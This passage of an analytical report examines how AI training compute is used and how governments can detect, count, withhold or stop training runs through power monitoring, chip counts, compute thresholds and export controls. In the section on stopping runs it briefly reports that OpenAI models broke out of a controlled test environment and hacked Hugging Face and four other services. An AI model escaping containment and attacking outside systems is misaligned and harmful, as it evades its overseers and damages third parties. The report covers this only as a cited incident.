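Old answers do become less typical of what the current model would write, so the updates gradually become less accurate. Developers limit this in two ways. They cap the age of the answers, and they adjust for the change in the model. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.3, the ratio is 1.5, and the algorithm limits how much influence such a token can have. *DORA* (2026) states the cap as

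$$v(\theta) - v(w_i) \leq K$$

where $v(\theta)$ is the version number of the model in training, $v(w_i)$ the version that wrote answer $i$, and $K$ the greatest lag allowed.

How large can $K$ be? In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Prime Intellect's engineers found that training on answers up to four steps old did no visible harm. Much larger delays can destabilise training, according to *GAC* (2026). *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the delay that builds up while the model writes an answer from the delay while the finished answer waits to be used in training. Better scheduling can shorten the wait, but the writing takes longer as developers train models on longer tasks. Some systems get round this by loading new parameters partway through an answer.

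### INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used this tolerance to spread reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-parameter model over the internet. Volunteers around the world generated the answers, on more than 800 machines by Epoch AI's count, while one trusted cluster made all the updates. Each round used 16 answers to each of 256 problems.

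Sending the 62 GB of parameters to the volunteers took 14 minutes on average. In the main run, a full batch of checked answers was ready about 29 minutes later, or 43 minutes after the parameters were released. The trainer needed about 21 minutes per round, so by then it was two rounds ahead. By accepting answers that old, Prime Intellect kept both the trainer and the volunteers busy almost all the time.

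Volunteers might cheat, for instance by running a smaller model, so each one also sent a compact record of the model's internal numbers, which Prime Intellect could check against its own calculation. Checking an answer is much faster than generating one because a chip can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once but has to generate them one by one.

The generators used about 4.5 times as much compute as the trainer, or roughly 82% of the total. Since generating a token takes about $2N$ FLOP and training on it takes at least $6N$, this ratio, taken literally, means that the volunteers generated more than 13 tokens for each one used in training. Part of the explanation is that the trainer discarded every problem on which all 16 answers got the same score, but the ratio may also partly reflect the capacity of the volunteers' chips rather than useful work.

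INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model Prime Intellect started from. It scored 78.8 on a mathematics competition, up from 76.6, and 67.8 on a coding test, up from 66.1, but got a little worse at following instructions. QwQ-32B had already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. The run is good evidence that the division of labour works, but weak evidence about how capable a model it can produce. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

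For a frontier model, the generators would need faster connections. Sending out DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters in 16-bit numbers would take 12 hours at the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved, but about four minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. Separate data centers could therefore share the generating work much more easily than home users could.

Large developers already use the asynchronous approach, and Jaghouar and colleagues name Llama 4 as an example. A large synchronised cluster may not suit reinforcement learning well. The latest MLPerf benchmarks include a reinforcement learning test on a 397-billion-parameter model, and Hardwareluxx reports that this test gained far less from larger clusters than the DeepSeek-V3 test did.

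### How do developers divide their compute?

Until about September 2024, developers used around 100 times as much compute to pretrain most language models as to post-train them, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Then they learned to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and took far less additional compute because post-training had been so small. Epoch roughly estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

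Epoch concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. OpenAI seems to have chosen a smaller model and focused on post-training because post-training a model the size of GPT-4.5 as heavily would have taken too much time and too many experiments. The delay would have put OpenAI at a disadvantage to its competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

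All of this is inference from outside OpenAI, and it covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

Epoch also expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the prediction is hard to check without a figure for its training compute.

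The evidence on experiments is somewhat better. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The estimate combines press reports of total spending with Epoch's own calculations of what the runs cost. The MiniMax and Z.ai filings mentioned earlier also suggest that final runs account for a minority of research compute spending.

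Many experiments, but not all, are small enough to run side by side on parts of a cluster. An OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A literature review in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the most important advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

These figures don't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning. In February 2026, Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, wrote that there was too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend. It is still possible to calculate what different splits would mean. If reinforcement learning takes $r$ times as much compute as pretraining, and the trainer accounts for 1 part in 5.5 of it as in INTELLECT-2, then

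$$\text{share that needs a synchronised cluster} = \frac{1 + r/5.5}{1 + r}$$

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Share of training that needs a synchronised cluster |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 93% |
| Equal | 59% |
| 10 times | 26% |

If a developer keeps its pretraining run the same size and adds ten times as much reinforcement learning, pretraining's share of training compute falls, but it still needs the same cluster. GPT-5 is a different case because its pretraining run itself seems to have shrunk.

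### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Better methods and better data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute each year. Researchers disagree widely about how much less.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares how well about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 predict words in standard collections of text. It adapts the Chinchilla formula for loss so that each parameter and each token counts for more in later years. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold per year. This estimate covers pretraining only.

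Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{training compute}) + b$$

where $k$ is how much extra compute helps and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 per year. With their average $k$ of 0.168, the compute for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

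$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

per year. But $k$ comes from only three families of Llama models, with four models in each. The first two families give a factor of 4 or 5, and the third gives 20. Including the statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and picks out those that reached each level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. The required compute fell by a factor of 16 per year at the median level, or 60 on a weighted average.

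How long would it take until a capability that now needs $10^{26}$ FLOP needs only $10^{25}$? If compute falls by a factor of $f$ each year, the answer is

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln f}\ \text{years}$$

| Estimate | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Combined benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |
| Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

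On H100s at 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of $10^{26}$ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips and one of $10^{25}$ needs about 3,200. Estimates of how soon a few thousand chips could be enough for a capability that takes tens of thousands today range from less than a year to more than two years.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest leaves out the gains from reasoning models. The highest follows the most efficient model at each level, while the other two include models from developers who cared less about saving compute. Benchmarks can also exaggerate recent progress, since some developers train their models to do well on them.

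All three estimates are also uncertain. Anson Ho, a lead author of both the 3-times and the 6-times estimates, accepts that the 3-times figure could be far off because it assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. His own best guess is 10 times per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's author expects about 20 times over the next year, which is slower than the headline number, with an interval of 2 to 200.

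Some of the measured progress may depend on large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design. According to Ho's account of the results, the Transformer needed about 6 times less compute at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Because the advantage grew with scale, developers gained efficiency by making their runs larger. A developer whose runs stay small would miss part of this gain. These experiments were tiny, though, so applying them to modern models requires a long extrapolation.

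Much of the rest probably comes from better data, including text written by other models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but someone has to train the stronger model first.

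### Matching the frontier and reaching it

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026. But leading developers benefit from better methods too. A developer can use a sixfold saving in compute to train the same model with a sixth of the chips, or keep all its chips and train a better model. Frontier developers have generally kept their chips and bought more. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

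Reinforcement learning still depends on pretraining, because it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Before the INTELLECT-2 run, Jaghouar and colleagues tried to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a collection of mathematics problems, and it barely improved until they removed the problems that were too easy or too hard for it. Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. A smaller pretraining run can sometimes be enough for the best model of its time, as it was for GPT-5, but that run was still large.

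Followers also have to work out how the leaders built their models. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and in practice it would have to run many experiments first.

Suppose a follower can use at most $10^{25}$ FLOP per run and the leader uses $10^{26}$. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold per year, the follower matches the leader's current model in about 15 months, with the same 3,200 H100s. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold per year, as Epoch estimates they have recently, the leader's run will by then use about $8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Finishing that run in 90 days would take around 250,000 H100s, or 50,000 to 100,000 GB300s.

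## What does the requirement let a government see, count and stop?

A government that wanted some control over frontier AI could try to act on the data, the algorithms, the researchers or the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for the chips. They give four reasons:

- Chips in large numbers are detectable, because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power.
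- They are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it.
- They are quantifiable, since officials can count them and look up how fast each one is.
- Very few companies can make them.

Data and algorithms are much harder to control than chips, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

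Three of these four reasons (exclusion, counting and the shortage of suppliers) matter because a run needs many chips, wherever they are. The fourth, easy detection, depends on the chips sharing a site, and engineers are already finding ways to split a run across sites.

### How much power a run draws

Power use determines the size of most of what is visible from outside a data center, such as cooling equipment and electrical substations. Colossus, the predecessor of Colossus 2, had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 MW, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That is 1.5 kW per chip, including each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the facility. Sastry and colleagues similarly calculate that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 MW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

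| Run or site | Chips | Power at 1.5 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 3 MW |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 25 MW |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 | 48 MW |
| Colossus in early 2025 | 200,000 | 300 MW |
| A site with a million such chips | 1,000,000 | 1.5 GW |

The largest sites are now well above 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 MW in November. Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. (Colossus 2 still leads in computing capacity, which depends on the type of chip as well as on power.)

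Newer chips each draw more power but do more arithmetic per watt. If Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch projected, then each GB300 there accounts for a little over 2 kW and does the work of about 2.5 H100s. A 90-day run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the largest published estimate for one model, would need about 240 MW on H100s but only 70 to 140 MW on GB300s. A developer that could wait 180 days would need half as much power. A longer run may therefore be easier to hide, because it can use a smaller site.

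Epoch includes a site only if it will reach roughly 100 MW when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Smaller sites are harder to find. Today's giant data centers are easy to see, but a training run as large as any with a published estimate could fit in a building near the bottom of Epoch's range.

### What shows from above

Epoch AI has no official powers, so its work suggests roughly the least a government could learn. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases, then look for them in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

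The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the power. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the researchers count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from features such as the number and size of its fans, and calculate

$$\text{power for computing} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

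American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often includes blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Construction takes many months, so a government would usually learn about a site's capacity long before a training run began there.

The estimates are rough. Epoch's figure for a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated the site's power at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW. The estimate was 89,000 until a revision that November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

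The Horinger figures also suggest that weaker chips make a site more conspicuous. Horinger needs about 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs about 0.9 kW. To do the same training in the same time, a developer using Huawei's chips would need more than twice as much power and cooling.

Some sites are much harder to identify from the outside. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, though nobody had shown that this would work for an AI supercomputer. A hidden data center would still have to release its heat, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says infrared images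 can reveal undeclared sites.

As of early December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That is impressive for work based mostly on public sources. But most of the companies announce their sites and file permits for them, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the method would find a site whose owner wanted to hide it.

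Such an owner could also divide a run among several sites. Splitting would conceal very little in Epoch's scenario of a 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites, because each site would still draw hundreds of megawatts. A smaller run would be easier to hide. The run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on GB300s would need only 7 to 14 MW at each of ten sites. Even if DiLoCo raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.6, as Epoch's formula for ten replicas implies, each site would draw no more than about 22 MW.

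Kryś and colleagues warn that spreading a run across sites makes it harder to detect and shut down. But they stress that low-communication training doesn't reduce the compute needed. The owner of those ten sites would still have to acquire 50,000 to 100,000 GB300s without anyone noticing.

### Training or serving customers?

A satellite image doesn't show what the chips are doing. Developers use the same kinds of chips to train models and to answer users' requests, and a cloud company may rent part of a site to someone else. Epoch lists three users for Colossus 2: its owner SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic. Epoch's researchers often can't tell who uses a site, or how much of it they use, because the contracts are secret.

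Serving customers is also a substantial use of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues cite older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that running finished models accounted for 80% to 90% of AI work on their hardware. Those figures predate chatbots, but they are a reason not to assume that a large site is mostly for training.

A government could learn somewhat more from an electricity meter than from a satellite. Epoch AI reports that AI data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, and a large training run keeps its power use high for weeks. But Ansari notes that weather models or molecular simulations can look similar, and that no published study measures how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

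Sudden swings in power use, like those at Llama 3's site, might be a better clue, because training chips in lockstep causes them. Serving customers shouldn't cause such sharp swings, because their requests are independent of one another. But operators have their own reasons to smooth the swings out, and Meta already does.

Recognising AI training is easier with data from inside the cluster. Ansari reports that classifiers have done so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power, network traffic and how busy the chips are. That result comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on an operator that disguises its work. The classifiers also do worse when training is spread over several providers.

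Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training a model and serving customers less useful. Most of its compute can go into generating answers, as it did in INTELLECT-2, and that is the same calculation as answering a customer. A monitor that detected only pretraining would have classified most of INTELLECT-2's compute as ordinary use.

### Counting chips

The arithmetic that gives the number of chips needed for a run also gives the most training an owner can do with a known number of chips. An owner with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can do at most about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days. The limit applies whether the chips are in one building or twenty, and whether or not they work in lockstep. It rises with time, so an inspector who counted only chips would have to keep watching for as long as a run could last.

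Public data on the world's total number of AI chips are surprisingly good. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up the chips sold or shipped by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and media reports. According to Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center*, the total grew from about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in Epoch's December 2025 estimate to 20.2 million by the end of March 2026. Of those 20.2 million, 5.2 million were at sites that Epoch was tracking.

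In December 2025, Epoch AI used figures that put the largest single site at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but it now gives 470,000 for the end of that month. In March 2026 the largest site had 690,000, about 3% of the world total. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, the world total would have passed 30 million by the end of September, and the 1.1 million projected for Colossus 2 would still be only about 3% of it.

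The largest sites hold a small share of the world's chips. The leading AI developers also use less than half of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025.

Sales figures are too coarse to reveal a hidden cluster. Most of Epoch's intervals span about a factor of two, so the total is uncertain by millions of chips. The 161,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would be less than 1% of the March 2026 stock. To notice they were missing, a government would need delivery records from the manufacturers and some way to check where the chips went afterwards.

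Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, of what type and for how long, so they can bill for them. Ansari considers these records the most readily available way to monitor compute. But each company has records only of its own customers, and developers that own their chips don't appear in them.

### Who can withhold chips?

Whoever holds a chip can disconnect anyone else who uses it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic relies on Amazon for chips at New Carlisle, and OpenAI relies on Oracle at Abilene. In such cases, a government could act through the company that owns the chips as well as through the developer.

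The supply chain gives it further places to act, and these differ in how concentrated they are:

- Chip design is the least concentrated. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied about 65.5% of the computing power shipped by the five designers that Epoch tracks, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google supplied about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei the rest.
- TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Sastry and colleagues put its share of contract manufacturing for advanced chips at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making up the rest.
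- Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.
- TSMC depends on machines that print very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them.

Google has been putting pressure on Nvidia's lead. Shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. This weakens the argument for acting on Nvidia alone but hardly affects the argument about manufacturing, where new competitors need many years and billions of dollars.

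According to Epoch AI, a single component, high-bandwidth memory, is the main limit on Huawei's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

All this restricts a developer only if it needs a lot of chips. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 were equivalent to about 0.01% of the world's stock in March 2026, and controls on suppliers are unlikely to be tight enough to keep so few from a developer. Keeping 100,000 chips from one is more realistic, but it gets harder as production grows. The 161,000 H100s in the example above equal less than 4% of what the five designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

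The need for chips to work in step adds little to a government's ability to exclude others from frontier training. In principle, a government could allow the sale of chips but withhold the fast links between them. However, DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s despite their slower links. Kryś and colleagues still think export controls may be more useful if they cover memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers.

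Withholding chips also works better before training than after. A finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips to run. This is one reason they think governments can't rely on regulating use alone.

### Stopping a run

A developer can stop a training run and restart it from a checkpoint. Llama 3's pretraining recovered from hundreds of interruptions, some of them planned. These routine stops are better evidence that a large pretraining run can be paused and resumed than anything companies have done for safety reasons.

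The main cost of stopping a training run is idle equipment. Epoch estimates that the computing hardware for a one-gigawatt site costs about $26 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $14 million a day, or $200 million for a two-week stop. The cost could be much lower if the owner used the chips for something else during the stop, such as serving customers.

A government could stop ordinary synchronous training without reaching all the chips, because switching off one replica would stop the others. But Meta's FT-HSDP and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo let the other replicas continue when one stops, whether a chip broke or a court ordered the shutdown. If a developer divided its chips equally into eight replicas at eight sites, closing one site would reduce training speed by about an eighth.

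A developer can also resume a stopped run on another cluster from a saved checkpoint. At the size per parameter that Foreman measured, a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be about 19 TB, which would take around 25 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. To keep a run stopped, a government would have to control the checkpoint or watch every other cluster large enough to continue the run.

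The length of a run determines how long a government has to act. Two or three months is enough for an inspection and perhaps a legal dispute. On the largest sites, though, a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP could finish in one to two weeks if the owner used all the chips for it.

In 2026, OpenAI publicly said it had paused AI training for two weeks, an example of a developer stopping its own work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July the company's models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also concerned that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks.

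OpenAI paused only some of its training. It says that right after the incident it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it tightened security. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that some smaller training and evaluation work had resumed by late August, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

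OpenAI acknowledged that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". So a leading developer can stop valuable work for weeks and restart some of it. But these measures mainly affected reinforcement learning, and the largest run on the list hadn't begun, so they provide little evidence about halting a synchronised pretraining run halfway through.

They were also voluntary. OpenAI decided what to pause and for how long, and the public learned of it mainly from OpenAI's announcements. Satellite images would probably have shown no difference, since the buildings and cooling equipment were still there and the company could have used the chips for other work.

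## Which rules and proposals rely on the requirement, and do they hold?

Governments and researchers have designed rules around the total compute of a training run, the links between its chips, the chips themselves, and the run or cluster as a whole. Rules that depend on fast links or a shared site have become much less effective over time. Those based on the number of chips have held up better, but they too weaken as developers learn to get more capability from fewer chips.

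### Thresholds on total compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises the laws that set these thresholds. The table uses that summary and adds the number of H100s needed to reach each threshold in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Late 2026 | H100s for 90 days |
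|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Safety evaluations, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour | In force | 3,200 |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Transparency, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | In force | 32,000 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | $10^{26}$ FLOP ($10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Report the run, cybersecurity and risk management to the government | Revoked in January 2025 | 32,000 |

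New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP. The European law also requires developers above its threshold to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California can fine a developer up to $1 million.

Developers calculate the compute themselves. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to check their figures.

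Checking would matter most for models near a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, is clearly above the European threshold and below the Californian one. By the $6ND$ formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 3% below the European threshold, but the formula leaves out part of the attention calculation and all of post-training. A regulator would need DeepSeek's own records to know whether the model is above the threshold.

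### Why a fixed number ages

Frontier runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the European threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. The AI Act allows updates but contains no formula for them.

Better methods cause the opposite problem, because models below the threshold become more capable. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $f$ each year, then after $t$ years a run of $C$ FLOP achieves what would originally have taken

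$$C \times f^{\,t}$$

About three years have passed since the US order of October 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen sixfold a year, as estimated from combined benchmarks, a run just below the order's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP today would match one of about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP using 2023 methods. If it has fallen threefold a year, the run would match one of $2.7 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. These are extrapolations, because nobody had trained a model with close to either amount of compute in 2023. But both rates imply that models below the threshold can be more capable now than in 2023, and raising the threshold to keep up with larger runs would leave even more capable models outside it.

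Reinforcement learning also makes it unclear which computation should count toward a threshold. Suppose a developer uses $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for pretraining and another $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ for reinforcement learning, divided between generating answers and updating the model in the same proportions as in INTELLECT-2. The total is $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, above the European threshold. Excluding the computation used to generate answers, it is about $6.4 \times 10^{24}$, below the threshold. A threshold is therefore of little use unless the law also specifies which calculations count. According to Ansari, Casper and colleagues have proposed principles for counting this computation but acknowledge that technical ambiguities leave loopholes.

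A model can become more capable with little additional training compute by learning from a stronger model or by working longer on each answer. Ansari concludes that regulators will eventually have to supplement thresholds with tests of what models can do.

Thresholds can still be applied earlier than such tests, because a developer knows its compute budget before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. A regulator can therefore use a threshold to decide which runs to look at first, even if it is a poor measure of how dangerous the finished model is.

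### The export rule on fast links

The clearest attempt to act on the links between chips came from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send certain advanced chips to China. A chip needed one only if it met both of these conditions:

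- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more, counting both directions and leaving out its memory.
- Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

$$990 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

or more than three times the limit. Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed, so it was just as far over. But Nvidia had lowered the rate at which it exchanges data from 900 to 400 GB per second. Because the rule required both conditions, the company could sell the H800 to China without a licence.

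DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on these chips. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report describes several ways in which its engineers reduced the traffic or hid the delay:

- They saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, the division of work that needs the fastest links.
- They sent each token to experts on at most four servers.
- They arranged the forward and backward passes so that most exchanges took place while the chips were calculating.
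- They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

The last measure diverted about 15% of the units from training arithmetic to communication. It is hard to say how much of that loss came from the export rule. Limiting the number of servers per token mainly reduces traffic on the network between servers, which would also have been worthwhile with H100s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition on the transfer rate of a chip's links. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that other chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, confirms the change. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough for a data-center chip to need a licence.

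The revised rule also covered chips with a score of 1,600 or more if their performance density (the score divided by the chip's area) was at least 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could have combined several smaller chips to get performance similar to that of one restricted chip. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily described this concern as "chiplet workarounds".

The changes took effect on 17 November 2023, so the H800 had been outside the controls for about 13 months. The US government had learned that a chip with slower links to other chips could still do most of the same training.

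### Would a stricter limit on links work?

The H800's links were still quite fast, so its example doesn't show that every limit on link speed would fail. Ansari describes a much stricter idea, which grew out of a request for comments by the Bureau. Under it, chips could exchange data quickly within an approved group, called a pod, but at less than 1 GB per second with chips outside the pod.

In Llama 3's pretraining, each chip sent about 12.6 GB per step to its counterparts in the other replicas. Under a limit of 1 GB per second, that would take almost 13 seconds. A normal step takes six, so ordinary synchronous training across pods would take at least twice as long. But if the replicas exchanged data only once every 100 steps, as low-communication methods allow, the delay would average about 0.13 seconds per step. For this reason, Ramiah and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, call the long-term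 value of such limits "increasingly questionable."

The necessary chips also don't exist yet. Ansari found no calculation of a speed limit that would prevent frontier training without restricting scientific computing.

The revoked US order also required reports on clusters with a capacity above $10^{20}$ operations per second and networks faster than 100 gigabits per second. That capacity is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The rule applied to machines in a single data center, so it relied on both fast links and a shared site. It would easily have covered today's largest sites, but would have done little to cover a run split across several smaller ones.

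### Who can buy the chips

After 2023, the main American controls depended on how powerful a chip was and who would receive it. The revised rule extended licence requirements to many countries besides China, because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips or run data centers abroad. Applications for China faced a presumption of denial, while those for most of the added countries faced a presumption of approval.

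The government can also approve the exports. Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), a tabloid article on records released by a House committee chairman, puts the number of AI chips approved for export to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 at 879,868. They included Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. The approvals don't show how many chips arrived, and the total mixes stronger and weaker types. But it is more than five times the 161,000 H100s that the largest training run with a published estimate would need to finish in 90 days, so licensing decisions can matter more than the technical limits.

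The Trump administration also stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration measure that would have extended chip controls to countries around the world, according to a former congressman's opinion column in Townhall, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

Congress has since moved towards tighter controls through the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three measures:

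- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. The White House added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through data centers in other countries.
- The Chip Security Act would act against smuggling.
- The Match Act would require allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

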